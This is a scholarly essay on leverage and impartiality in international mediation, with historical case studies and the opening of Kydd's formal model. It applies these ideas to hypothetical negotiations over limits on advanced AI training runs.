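# Leverage and impartiality in mediators of disputes over advanced AI

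## What mediators do, and what leverage and impartiality mean

In international politics, mediation is help from a third party in reaching an agreement that the disputants remain free to refuse. Governments, the United Nations, regional organisations, clergymen and private individuals have mediated, mostly in wars and border disputes. Scholars disagree about what makes mediators succeed. Some stress power, the ability to reward agreement, punish refusal and guarantee the deal. Others stress trust, each side's belief that the mediator favours neither.

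Disputes over advanced artificial intelligence could raise the same question. Suppose two rival states and several companies would all accept limits on large training runs, the long computations on specialised chips that produce the most capable AI models, but none trusts the others to stop. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and a state that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres may reveal secrets. A mediator would have to carry the first proposals, suggest a ceiling and perhaps press whoever holds out. A powerful state could offer chips or threaten to withhold them, but it probably has companies of its own in the race. A small state with no AI industry would arouse less suspicion but might have little to offer except a place to meet.

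Disputes over advanced AI can involve both states and companies. States bargain over treaties and export rules, and the most important pair is the United States and China, which have held official talks on AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, make the decisions that a treaty would have to govern, and each is subject to its home government's law. Chip makers and cloud companies control the hardware. States without a frontier developer share the risks and may want a say. These parties can disagree about pace (how fast to train and release stronger models), incidents (who must report what when a system causes harm or escapes control), chips (who may buy them) and inspection (who may examine a model or a data centre, and how closely). A mediator who followed the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) would begin by working out whose consent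 the process needs, and might start with the parties willing to talk and bring in others later. That is risky when negotiating limits on training runs, because one large developer outside the talks could undo a limit that everyone else accepts.

### Mediation and neighbouring procedures

Zartman and Touval, in *International Mediation* (1985), distinguish mediation from arbitration by what the parties promise beforehand. An arbitrator follows a judicial procedure and issues a verdict that the parties have already committed to accept, whereas a mediator has no such commitment from them. According to a United Nations handbook on peaceful settlement, Chile and Argentina went through both procedures over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. They disagreed about how to carry out a 1977 arbitral award, and in January 1979 they accepted Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator.

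Good offices are a lighter form of help than mediation. The third party gets the disputants talking again and passes messages between them, whereas a mediator also puts forward proposals. The difference is small, and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 treat the two as interchangeable, but the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, requires whoever offers good offices to step back once direct talks resume. Good offices can also turn into mediation. In 1962 the moderator of secret talks on West New Guinea was first asked to help draft an agenda, but came to think that he would have to settle the agreement itself in those sessions.

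Verification comes after mediation, because a verifier checks whether the parties are keeping an agreement they have already made. The older procedure closest to verification is the commission of inquiry. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, the commission's report states the facts and leaves the parties free to decide what to do about them. In the dispute over training runs, a mediator would get the parties to agree on who may count the chips in a data centre, and a verifier would then count them.

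A broker is any third party that helps to bring about an agreement, whether as host, mediator, conference chair or guarantor. A convener supplies the venue, the invitation and the agenda but does not press for terms. A guarantor promises to reward compliance or punish breaches after the agreement is signed. One body can do several of these jobs. Kriesberg's *Formal and Quasi-Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) separates mediating services from the people who provide them, and allows that a "quasi-mediator" may belong to one of the adversaries. An engineer at one AI company who carries a proposal to former colleagues at a rival would fit this description.

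### Communicator, formulator, manipulator

Zartman and Touval name three roles, each more active than the one before. The communicator opens contact and carries offers that a party could not make directly without losing face. Romania did this when it helped arrange Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem.

A mediator acting as formulator supplies ideas, because the parties may be so firmly committed to their positions that they can no longer think of terms that would suit both. In the 1979 talks on Rhodesia, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, showed that an agreement could combine the constitution that the white government's party wanted with the free and fair election that the African nationalists wanted.

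A mediator acting as a manipulator uses its own resources to move the parties. In the summer of 1975, after talks on a second Israeli withdrawal in Sinai had broken down, the United States announced a reassessment of its Middle East policy, delayed military deliveries to Israel and put off considering its requests for new aid. Three years later, the United States brokered the Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt.

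When the mediator is a manipulator, the bargaining becomes three-sided. Each disputant can try to draw the mediator into a coalition, and the mediator can threaten to join the other side if talks fail. Zartman and Touval add that a party that expects to win has little use for a mediator, so the mediator may have to support the weaker side for a while to keep the stalemate going. The roles describe conduct, so one person can move between them, as Carrington did when he threatened to have Britain back an internal settlement in Rhodesia.

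### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is a mediator's ability to change what a party gains from agreeing or loses by refusing. Lists of its sources vary. Zartman and Touval named three: the parties' need for a solution, their sensitivity to the mediator shifting its weight, and side payments. Zartman's *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (2008) gives five: persuasion, extraction, termination, deprivation and gratification. Negotiation scholars often start from French and Raven's 1959 typology of power, which covers reward, coercion, expertise, legitimacy and identification, with information added later. *Power dynamics in negotiation* (2005) reviews this typology. When choosing a mediator, it helps to group the sources by what the mediator must possess: reward, punishment, information and legitimacy. The parties' own need for a settlement is a further source, which the mediator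 does not possess.

A mediator can offer rewards, as the American secretary of state Henry Kissinger did when he offered economic aid to the white settlers in Rhodesia. But rewards cost money, and they lose their force once the mediator has handed them over. Zartman gives the example of Cyprus, where the European Union had already promised the Greek Cypriots membership without conditions and so had nothing left to offer in return for their consent to a settlement.

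A mediator can punish a party by withholding a benefit or favoring the other side. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank have told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would get no development funds until they settled. Penalties cause resentment, and a mediator that breaks off ties with a party loses a way to communicate with it. If the pressure becomes too great, the party can withdraw its consent and end the mediation.

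Information influences parties indirectly. When a mediator reports that the other side will accept a lower ceiling on training runs, the report changes a party's estimate of what agreement would bring, but not what either side stands to lose. Its influence therefore depends on the mediator's credibility, meaning how far the party believes what the mediator says. Svensson, in *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), argues that insiders, such as local religious leaders, have an advantage here because they know more about the parties' strength and resolve, and because bluffing is riskier for them when they will go on living among the people they bluff.

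Legitimacy is the power to confer approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss humanitarian body, can improve or damage a government's reputation by judging how it treats prisoners. According to Zartman and Touval, this limited influence is enough because the humanitarian questions the ICRC handles seldom affect a government's vital interests. Limits on AI training might well affect those interests, so approval from a scientific body with high standing but no other leverage could have less influence than the ICRC's.

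In Zartman and Touval's account, the most important source of a mediator's leverage is the parties' need for a settlement. At Tashkent in 1966, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, put pressure on India and Pakistan by threatening to call off his mediation. Such a threat works only on parties that want the talks to succeed. A mediator can sharpen the parties' sense of need but cannot create it. Whatever the source of their leverage, mediators cannot safely promise one side more than the other will deliver, so their leverage over each side depends on their leverage over the other.

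### Four words that authors use differently

A mediator is biased if it cares more about one side's outcome or has closer prior ties to that side. It is neutral if it has no stake in the terms of the settlement. It is impartial if it conducts the mediation even-handedly, whatever its ties or interests. Perceived impartiality is the parties' belief that the mediator is treating them evenly. In the dispute over training runs, a government militarily allied with one of the two rivals is biased. A government with no special ties to either rival but a strong wish for strict limits is unbiased but not neutral. Either government could run the talks impartially, but might fail to convince the parties that it was doing so.

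Authors define these terms differently. The United Nations guidance describes an impartial mediator as one who treats everyone fairly and has no material interest in the outcome, which is part of neutrality as defined above. It still distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because a UN mediator must uphold certain universal principles. Svensson uses "neutral" to mean unbiased, describing mediators with no record of supporting one side. Zartman separates "source-bias", which lies in past ties, from "content-bias", which lies in present behaviour, such as giving the parties unbalanced benefits. Some older definitions required a mediator to be impartial. Svensson objects that if biased mediators do not count as mediators, no evidence can show whether bias helps or hurts.

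A mediator can also act impartially and still seem partial. During Sri Lanka's civil war, Norway supported the peace secretariat and related bodies of the Tamil Tigers, the weaker side, so that they could negotiate properly. Many in the Sinhalese majority saw this as partiality. Svensson sees a dilemma in any dispute between unequal parties, because treating them identically leaves the weaker one at a disadvantage, while helping it looks like taking sides. Talks between a superpower and a single company, or between a leading AI state and one far behind, would pose the same dilemma.

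Zartman and Touval also argue that parties need not see a mediator as impartial to accept it. Both sides in Rhodesia complained that the British and American mediators favoured their adversary, but accepted them because neither side expected to win the war. Pakistan accepted the Soviet Union in 1966 despite Moscow's earlier support for India. A mediator close to one party may be able to "deliver" it, meaning get it to accept terms, which makes the mediator attractive to the other party. Because Zartman and Touval worked from eight case studies, most of them successes, they can show that bias does not rule a mediator out, but not how often it does harm.

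### Leverage and bias as separate dimensions

Leverage and impartiality are separate qualities, though they are easy to confuse. Real mediators may be strong and partisan, strong and fair, weak and partisan, or weak and fair. In the table, leverage means only the mediator's own capacity to reward or punish, because even a weak mediator can benefit from the parties' need for a settlement.

| | Closer to one side | Not closer to either side |
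|---|---|---|
| **High leverage** | The United States between Israel and Egypt, 1975: a supporter of Israel that could delay its arms and aid | The Organization of American States, when it and the development bank withheld funds until the disputants settled |
| **Low leverage** | Algeria between Iran and the United States, 1980–81: it had access to people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, and few rewards or penalties of its own | The International Committee of the Red Cross: it relies on its standing as a guardian of the Geneva Conventions |

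The bottom row includes at least one success, since Algeria's mediation produced the Algiers Accords, which freed the American hostages in Tehran. Powerful mediators also differ in how biased they are. In *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?* (2009), Favretto compares powerful third parties and argues that a highly biased one makes a peaceful settlement likely, because the disputants are certain that it will use force to uphold the deal. When a powerful third party is less biased, they doubt its resolve, and talks tend to fail. Her argument depends on power and bias being different things.

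A team of mediators can have a mixture of ties that no single member has. In balanced mediation, the team includes at least one mediator close to each side. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) argues that such teams ease both the government's and the rebels' fears that the other side will break its word.

### What counts as success

Kleiboer, in *Understanding Success and Failure of International Mediation* (1996), calls mediation success an elusive notion. Part of the difficulty is that the term covers at least four different results: the parties accept the mediator and start talking, they sign an agreement, the terms are good, meaning that they address the causes of the dispute and include ways to uphold the agreement, and the agreement lasts.

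A mediator can be impartial, have leverage, or even broker a settlement without bringing about a lasting peace. Switzerland was impartial in the dispute between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, but its efforts brought no progress. In Darfur, mediators had enough leverage over one rebel faction to get it to sign an agreement in 2006, but Zartman, drawing on a study by Sean Brooks, notes that the agreement left out the other rebel groups and weakened the mediators' leverage over them. Algeria brokered a settlement between Iran and Iraq in 1975 that dealt with their river boundary and Iranian support for Kurdish rebels, but the two countries were at war five years later.

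The qualities that help a mediator at one stage can be useless or harmful at another. A reputation for fairness may persuade parties to negotiate without giving them a reason to concede anything. Pressure can get a party to sign terms it still dislikes, but the pressure usually ends when the mediator leaves. The parties are then often left with a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer today fails because one expects the other to break it later. The terms themselves can also have mixed effects. Svensson finds that mediators biased towards a government tend to produce agreements with amnesties for the government side. These amnesties make it easier for leaders to stop fighting, but they also let human-rights abusers go free.

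Researchers who use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of mediator. An article in E-International Relations, an online publication, cites several studies that report more success for biased or forceful mediators, and another, by Beardsley and colleagues, that favours neutral facilitation for durable peace. Raw success rates are also misleading because different mediators go to, or are accepted in, disputes of different difficulty (the selection effect). Svensson finds that insiders raise the chance of a negotiated settlement but also tend to take on the easiest conflicts. For an agreement to limit training runs, durability probably deserves the most weight of the four measures, because a developer that signs and then trains in secret could end up further ahead than if nobody had signed.

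## Case studies of mediated conflicts

Much of the case for biased and powerful mediators comes from histories of individual negotiations. In 1975 Saadia Touval, an Israeli political scientist, published an article on "biased intermediaries". Until then, as Zartman recalls, most scholars thought a mediator had to be unbiased, an idea they had probably borrowed from labour disputes. Touval was studying the Middle East, where Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was trying to improve his country's position through Henry Kissinger, whose government armed Israel.

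Ten years later, Zartman and Touval used eight cases to make a general argument about mediation. They argued that mediators intervene to serve their own interests, that parties accept them for the outcome they can deliver, and that a mediator close to one side can deliver that side's concessions. If they are right, a party may do better with a mediator close to its opponent than with one who has no ties to either side.

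### Why mediators intervene

Mediation uses a government's money, attention and reputation, so Zartman and Touval infer that governments mediate only when they expect something in return. Some mediate defensively, because a war between two allies weakens the alliance and a war between neighbours may give a rival power an opening. Others want influence and care little how the dispute ends, so long as the parties end up grateful to them or dependent on them. The Soviet Union had both motives at Tashkent, where it wanted to improve relations with Pakistan and keep China from becoming Pakistan's main friend. Small and medium-sized states have few other ways to raise their standing, and offering to mediate can spare them from choosing a side. Mediators are therefore seldom indifferent to the terms, although they can usually accept a wider range of outcomes than the disputants can.

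United Nations guidance, by contrast, calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation and rules out a material interest in the outcome. It says mediators should refuse outside support with conditions that affect their impartiality, keep away from other governments' punitive measures, make their criticisms in private, and hand over to someone else if they can no longer run a balanced process. They may still draw on incentives and disincentives that other actors offer, so that one body talks to the parties while another holds the reward. The advice reflects what experienced governments, mediators, religious leaders, scholars and former disputants believe, and is not based on a count of how often impartial mediators succeed.

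The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The UN objects to a material interest, whereas Zartman and Touval also count prestige and goodwill. It is hard to think of a mediator with no interest in prestige, so their claim is hard to dispute but uninformative. Princen (1992), in *Intermediaries in International Conflict*, made a more useful distinction between "principal" mediators, who have a stake in the disputed issues and can bargain over them, and "neutral" mediators, who have none. He found that the mediators with bargaining power were not always the most effective. Princen argues that some mediators can change the norms by which the disputants deal with each other precisely because they are powerless, and that powerful mediators cannot do this. One reason may be that a party can speak frankly to someone who cannot use the information against it.

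### Why parties accept a mediator

According to Zartman and Touval, a party decides whether to accept a mediator by comparing what it can expect from mediation with what it can expect from fighting on or talking directly. It also considers how a refusal would affect its relations with the mediator. It may hope for political cover when it makes concessions, or for a guarantee afterwards. Whether it thinks the mediator is impartial matters much less. When the Organization of African Unity set up commissions to mediate between its members, the disputants had an implicit say in who sat on them, so the commissions usually had a balance of each side's friends. Governments that turn away the Red Cross do so because they worry that admitting it would imply, in law, that an armed conflict exists, and seldom because they doubt its objectivity.

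Smith (1994), in *Mediator Impartiality*, replied that comparative studies lumped together different styles of mediation. He conceded that impartiality may matter less when a powerful mediator coerces the parties, but held that it is vital when mediation is private, voluntary and non-coercive. Those who demand an objective mediator and those who defend a biased one could then both be right, each about a different kind of mediator. Smith's point is plausible because a mediator that cannot penalize refusal has to rely on the parties' willingness to confide in it and come back.

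However, private mediators do not always present themselves this way. *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* (Stroup, 2026) examined the public statements of thirty-five private dialogue and mediation groups. Thirty-one heavily emphasized their expertise, but only about a third heavily emphasized their impartiality. Annual reports and websites are written partly for donors, so they are weak evidence of what disputants want. Stroup expects disputants to differ in what they want from a mediator. For example, a government may look for official authority, while a separatist movement may value skill in designing negotiations.

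Letting parties choose their mediator also has a drawback, according to Stroup, because when many mediators compete, a party can look for one that will not press it on the causes of the conflict. Parties may well pick mediators for the outcome they can deliver, as Zartman and Touval claim, but they may want a comfortable outcome.

### How closeness to one side can help

According to the delivery claim, the mediator uses its friendship with the favoured party to get that party to make concessions, which persuades the other side to make concessions too. This works only if the other side believes that the mediator can and will press its friend. Zartman later added that the mediator must give the favoured party something in the present as well as rely on past ties, as the United States did when it supplied Israel with arms while persuading it to withdraw from parts of Sinai and the Golan Heights.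 He also complained that game theorists had recently rediscovered the usefulness of bias without reading the older literature. That later work includes Andrew Kydd's 2003 model, in which a party believes a mediator because the mediator is on its side.

In Cyprus, the mediators' closeness to the Greek side won no concessions from it and confirmed Turkey's suspicions of bias. Turkey thought that the European Union, and to a lesser degree the UN, leaned towards the Greek side, and therefore expected them to bring the Greek Cypriots into an agreement. The UN mediators assumed that Turkey was the obstacle and worked mostly on Turkey. The European Union was open to a Greek veto because Greece was a member. In 2004 the Greek Cypriots voted down the UN's plan, though the Turkish Cypriots voted for it.

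### Camp David, 1978

The Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt fit Zartman and Touval's argument well. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, wanted the United States involved in the talks because it was Israel's main supplier of arms. He liked to say that the Americans held 99 per cent of the cards, meaning that only they could persuade Israel to change its position. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, depended on American weapons and aid, but he and his colleagues worried that President Jimmy Carter was too sympathetic to the Arab side.

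Begin and Sadat quarrelled in their first meetings, so Carter kept them apart for most of the thirteen days and carried proposals between their cabins. His staff wrote a single draft, collected objections from each side and revised it more than twenty times, so neither leader had to accept a text written by the other. When Sadat prepared to leave, Carter warned him that walking out would end Egypt's friendship with the United States. To make withdrawal from Sinai easier for Israel, the Americans offered to help build two air bases in the Negev desert to replace the ones it would lose.

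Begin agreed to let his parliament vote on removing the Israeli settlements in Sinai, and it approved their removal. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982. The United States then acted as a guarantor, giving both countries large amounts of aid and helping set up a multinational force to watch the border. The treaty outlasted Sadat, whom Egyptian militants assassinated in 1981.

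The accords also contained a framework for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza, which was never carried out. Carter believed that Begin had promised to build no new settlements while the autonomy talks lasted, but Begin said he had promised only a three-month freeze. The United States used its closeness to Israel to secure the return of land that Israel was prepared to trade for peace with Egypt, but not land that Begin's government wanted to keep. It is hard to say how much American pressure added even in Sinai, because Sadat had gone to Jerusalem the year before and both governments had strong reasons to settle before Carter invited them.

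### The Falklands, 1982

Four years later the United States again mediated between a close ally and a friendly country with which it had weaker ties, and this time it failed. On 2 April 1982 Argentina's military junta seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, spent most of the month flying between Washington, London and Buenos Aires. The junta had been helping the Americans in Central America and had expected them to stay out of the dispute. The British thought that Haig, as an ally, should not be even-handed about an invasion, and the Pentagon was already quietly supplying their task force.

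Haig proposed that both sides withdraw their forces, that an interim administration with American participation run the islands, and that negotiations settle their status by the end of the year. Argentina wanted assurance that the negotiations would end in Argentine sovereignty, while Britain wanted the troops out and the islanders' wishes respected. Haig also found that a concession from the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, did not bind the other officers in the junta. When Argentina rejected the plan, the United States announced on 30 April that it would support Britain, and imposed sanctions on Argentina. British forces retook the islands in June, after a war that killed about 900 people.

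By Zartman and Touval's reasoning, a mediator close to Britain should have appealed to Argentina. But Haig could not get Britain to accept what the junta needed, and Washington was unwilling to force an ally to reward the invasion of the Falklands. Haig could also threaten Argentina with open American support for Britain. Lord Carrington had made a similar threat over Rhodesia with some success, but Haig's failed, probably because the officers feared the humiliation of retreat more than American hostility. The United States then sided openly with Britain, which ended the mediation.

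American bias towards Britain does not explain the failure by itself. Later in the 1980s, the United States mediated between the same two countries again, though its ties to Britain were as close as before. Argentina's government had changed to a democracy, which needed something different from a mediator and sought out the United States because the Americans could bring the British to the table. Zartman, drawing on a study by Alejandro Corbacho, describes the result as a limited success. The two governments restored diplomatic relations, Britain acknowledged that the islands were disputed territory, and Argentina acknowledged the British presence. The Americans relied mainly on persuasion, and at the end they also renewed military supplies to Argentina.

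### The Algiers Accords, 1981

Algeria had few resources of this kind when it mediated between the United States and Iran. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had responded by imposing economic sanctions and freezing Iranian assets in American banks. Serious talks began only in September 1980, after direct approaches and a military rescue had failed. The Americans valued Algeria's access to Khomeini's circle, and the Iranians saw Algeria as a revolutionary, largely Muslim state that had fought its own war against a Western power. Zartman and Touval suggest that Algeria hoped its help would win goodwill among the American public, because the United States was supporting Morocco against an Algerian-backed movement in Western Sahara.

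Iran refused to negotiate directly with the United States, so Algerian diplomats carried the proposals and explained to each government what the other could legally and politically do. The accords were declarations by Algeria, to which Iran and the United States each subscribed. Iran would not release the hostages before it received the money, and the United States would not pay first, so the Americans moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could leave the account only when Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. All fifty-two flew out on 20 January 1981. A tribunal in The Hague took over the remaining financial claims and has since decided thousands of them.

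Pressure from Algeria played little part in the hostages' release. By Zartman and Touval's own account, the hostages had already served their purpose in Iran's internal politics, Iran was at war with Iraq, and a new American administration was about to take office. Algeria had access to one side, and both sides trusted it enough to act on its certificate. Its role was closer to that of the mediators Smith and Princen describe than to that of a patron who gets a client to agree. A similar escrow could also be useful in a dispute over AI. A third party with no hold over either rival might keep a payment or a shipment of chips until inspectors had confirmed that the other side had complied.

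### The Beagle Channel, 1978–84

Chile and Argentina disputed three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel and the rights over a large area of the South Atlantic that came with them. In an arbitration under the British Crown, five judges from the International Court of Justice awarded the islands to Chile. The Crown approved their decision in 1977, and Argentina declared it void in January 1978. For *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, Laudy interviewed negotiators from both countries about what came next. By December both armies had mobilised. According to one report, Argentina had planned to invade on 22 December but postponed for a day because of bad weather. On the 23rd Pope John Paul II told both governments he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré.

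Chile, which had won the arbitration, wanted a mediator that respected international law and had enough power that Argentina could not ignore its proposals. Argentina wanted a neutral mediator, by which it meant one willing to set the arbitration aside and start afresh, which would have been to its advantage. The Vatican satisfied both governments. Neither would have been satisfied with the United States, which had little influence left with them because the Carter administration had criticised both regimes over human rights and suspended arms sales to them.

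Laudy calls the Pope "a neutral mediator with leverage". The Pope had no money or troops to offer, but both populations were overwhelmingly Catholic, and a government that defied him would have had to justify that to its own citizens. The Church held peace rallies and special masses, and Samoré sometimes rebuked the two leaderships in the press. This leverage could make war politically damaging, but it could not compel either government to accept particular terms.

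To appear impartial, Samoré spent as much time with General Augusto Pinochet in Chile as with the Argentine president, even when he and Pinochet had almost nothing to discuss. He could also be devious. When the foreign ministers came to Montevideo in January 1979 to sign their request for mediation, they found that he had added a clause renouncing force and requiring the armies to withdraw. The Argentines deliberated at length before signing. Two of his methods would have breached the UN's later advice that mediators be transparent and avoid public criticism.

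In Rome he met the delegations separately, questioned them relentlessly and told each very little of what the other had said, so both could speak candidly. He began with side issues such as fishing and navigation, and kept Antarctica and the Straits of Magellan off the agenda. In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share the resources of a wide zone of sea around them. Chile accepted. Argentina never formally replied, but later sent a note expressing grave misgivings. For the next three years the Vatican mostly dealt with new crises, including a border closure in 1981 and Argentina's decision to let a treaty on judicial settlement lapse.

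The deadlock ended after the Falklands War, which Haig had failed to prevent. Defeat discredited the junta, and Raúl Alfonsín won the presidency in 1983 on a platform that included ending the dispute with Chile. In June 1984 the Vatican made what it called its last proposal and said that a rejection would end the mediation. Both governments accepted. Chile kept the islands but settled for a narrow strip of territorial sea. Argentine voters approved the treaty in a referendum, and the foreign ministers signed it in November.

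Every negotiator Laudy interviewed thought the two countries would have gone to war without the Vatican. The Argentine negotiators also told him that no agreement was possible before Alfonsín took office. The mediation thus prevented a war and kept talks going for five years, but it did not persuade the junta to give up the islands. Patience may have been the Vatican's main advantage, since an elected leader who had staked his reputation on the talks would have wanted a result sooner. Laudy finds that the Vatican had no interest in the islands but that the new pope wanted a role in international diplomacy. Princen can still call the mediator neutral, even though Zartman and Touval can count the pope's ambition as an interest.

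### The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025

In the war between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, no single mediator was close to both sides, but the four mediators together provided balance. The United States supplied Israel with weapons and defended it in the UN Security Council. Qatar hosted Hamas's political office, Turkey had long been friendly to Hamas, and Egypt controlled Gaza's only border crossing that did not lead into Israel. Israel distrusted Qatar and Turkey, and Hamas regarded the United States as a party to the war.

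The United States, Qatar and Egypt had already brokered a ceasefire in January 2025, which collapsed in March when Israel resumed its offensive. On 9 September Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas's negotiators were meeting. The attack on the territory of an American partner angered President Donald Trump. On 29 September he had the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, phone Qatar from the White House to apologise, and the same day he announced a twenty-point plan with Netanyahu beside him. Qatar, Egypt and Turkey pressed Hamas to accept it. Hamas agreed to release the hostages but left open whether it would disarm. Trump treated the answer as a yes and told Israel to stop bombing.

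The ceasefire began on 10 October. Three days later Hamas freed the last twenty living hostages and Israel released nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees. That day the leaders of the four mediating countries signed a declaration in Egypt, with neither Israel nor Hamas present. In November the UN Security Council endorsed the American plan. The full-scale war stopped, but Israeli strikes killed hundreds of Palestinians in the following months, and Hamas's disarmament and the governance of Gaza remained unsettled.

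Each patron appears to have moved its own side, as Zartman and Touval would expect, and each had to believe that the others were doing the same. But largely the same mediators, with much the same ties, had brokered an earlier deal that collapsed. In October Turkey was more closely involved, Washington was more willing to press Netanyahu, and both combatants had fought for another half-year. One case cannot show which of these changes made the difference. The patrons had most success with an exchange that each party could complete in a few days. They achieved less on disarmament and withdrawal, which would require each party to give up protection it could not easily recover.

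### The United States and Iran, 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the United States became a party to the dispute, and no mediator had the power to coerce it. Oman and Qatar had facilitated earlier talks, but they came under Iranian fire early in the war, and Pakistan took over. Pakistan borders Iran, its embassy in Washington has long housed the office that represents Iranian interests there, and its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, could call Trump directly. On 6 April Iran sent its ten-point terms through the Pakistanis, according to The Media Line's *How Pakistan Became the Broker of the US-Iran Ceasefire* (2026), and a two-week ceasefire followed hours before Trump's deadline for new strikes.

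By mid-May the prospects for a lasting settlement were fading. Qatar had refused to mediate while Iran was attacking it, but the attacks had stopped, and the US and Iran now asked for its help. On 11 June, with the two sides exchanging strikes again and a Qatari team stuck on the runway in Tehran, Trump threatened a heavy attack that night. Qatar's emir phoned him to argue that a deal was close, and Trump called off the strikes. This account comes from the Associated Press report *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal*, which relied on six anonymous officials and diplomats, three of them Pakistani. Pakistani officials have an obvious reason to stress Pakistan's role. The White House declined to comment, and Iran and Qatar did not respond. *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues,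 2026) gives a similar account, in which the Pakistanis handled competing drafts for weeks before a Qatari push helped to close the deal.

The mid-June agreement aimed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lift the American blockade of Iran, and it gave the parties sixty days to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme. At a further meeting in Switzerland, they set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes, and a direct line to prevent incidents in the strait. In late June 2026, they had a truce and a timetable for talks but still no final settlement. According to The Media Line's *Swiss Talks Put Qatar and Pakistan at the Center*, the two governments were already describing the terms differently. Iranian officials spoke of waived export restrictions and released assets, while the Americans stressed limits on how Iran could use the money.

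Both mediators had an interest in peace, Pakistan because it borders Iran and Qatar because Iran had bombed it. Neither was neutral in the UN's sense, but both parties accepted them. Their influence on Washington came from personal access. Trump said of the April ceasefire that he "did it as a favor to Pakistan". The remark may be flattery, but he probably would not have made it about a mediator he resented. A former Australian diplomat quoted by the Associated Press put more weight on timing, saying that Munir's connections became valuable once both sides were keen to settle.

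Of these cases, this one and Algeria's most resemble a dispute over AI between the United States and China, because a superpower was a party to both. U Thant, the UN secretary-general, was in the same position when he mediated between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In such disputes a mediator can carry drafts, buy time and vouch for the other side's intentions, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish a refusal.

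### What case studies can and cannot show

A good case study follows the mediator's moves and the parties' responses in order, so it can show how an influence worked. Laudy's interviews show that Argentina changed its position after it changed its government. A table that listed the Beagle Channel as a success for a neutral mediator would leave this out. A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. Pakistan's acceptance of Soviet mediation in 1966 disproves the view that parties accept only mediators they think unbiased, and Haig's failure disproves the view that a powerful friend of one side can always bring about a settlement.

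Case studies cannot show how often a kind of mediator succeeds, because scholars choose the cases after learning how they ended. Most of Zartman and Touval's cases were successes, while four of the five cases that Zartman introduced in 2008 were failures and the fifth was a limited success. Even combined, the two collections would not give a success rate, because they omit offers that parties ignored and talks that broke down before outsiders heard of them. Famous mediators also tend to enter unusual disputes, such as one between two Catholic countries with a pope willing to mediate, and studying those disputes in more detail cannot correct this selection effect.

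Comparing cases with the same mediator removes part of the difficulty. The United States was close to one side both at Camp David, where it succeeded, and over the Falklands, where it failed. It was also as close to Britain when it failed in 1982 as when it made some progress later in the decade. These comparisons suggest that a mediator's ties matter less than what the parties need at the time. But each comparison involves only two cases, and the leaders, the stakes and the military situation also differed between them.

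## Formal models of mediator credibility

Mediators often try to win a concession by warning one side that the other will fight without it. Haig truthfully gave Argentina this warning over the Falklands, but its president did not believe him. Game theorists try to explain such failures by working out, from what each party wants and knows, what a self-interested mediator would say and whether anyone should believe it. The best-known result comes from *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), in which Kydd argues that a party will accept advice to give way only from a mediator on its own side.

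Kydd's example of a successful mediator is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in June 1999 while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Because Russia sympathised with Serbia, Milošević had little reason to suspect the Russians of bluffing for NATO. Kydd himself cites a contrary account by Andrew Stigler, who argues that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

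### Kydd's model

Two parties, A and B, bargain over something they can divide, such as territory. A would rather keep the present division than fight. Whether B prefers fighting depends on what a fight would cost it, which only B knows. B is called resolute if that cost is low.

The game begins when chance sets B's cost and gives the mediator a hint about it that is right more often than wrong. The mediator then tells A, truthfully or not, that B's costs are high or low. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. Economists call the mediator's statement cheap talk because it has no direct effect on payoffs and affects the outcome only by changing what A believes. The mediator loses something if talks fail, and it may also care how the parties divide the prize. Kydd calls it biased towards A if it prefers the divisions that A prefers, and unbiased if it wants a deal but is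 indifferent between divisions.

A bigger demand brings A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. A therefore demands more if it learns that B is probably weak, which raises the risk of war, and concedes more if it learns that B is probably resolute, which lowers the risk. This means an unbiased mediator that wants to avoid war will always call B resolute and counsel restraint, whatever it believes about B. A can work this out, so it ignores the advice.

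A mediator that favours A wants A to know when it thinks B is weak, because A can then hold out for a larger share. A can therefore take the mediator seriously when it warns that B is strong, since it would have reported weakness if it had seen any.

### A worked example

Suppose A can demand 70 out of 100 or settle for 50, which B will always accept. If talks break down, A gets 30. The mediator has looked into B's position and privately judges B to be either yielding (with probability 60 per cent) or resolute (40 per cent). B rejects the high demand with probability 10 per cent if the mediator judges it yielding, and 90 per cent if the mediator judges it resolute.

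Without the mediator's judgement, A estimates a 42 per cent chance that B will reject the high demand (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). A's expected payoff from demanding 70 is 0.58 × 70 + 0.42 × 30 = 53.2, which is better than 50. So A demands 70, and talks break down 42 per cent of the time.

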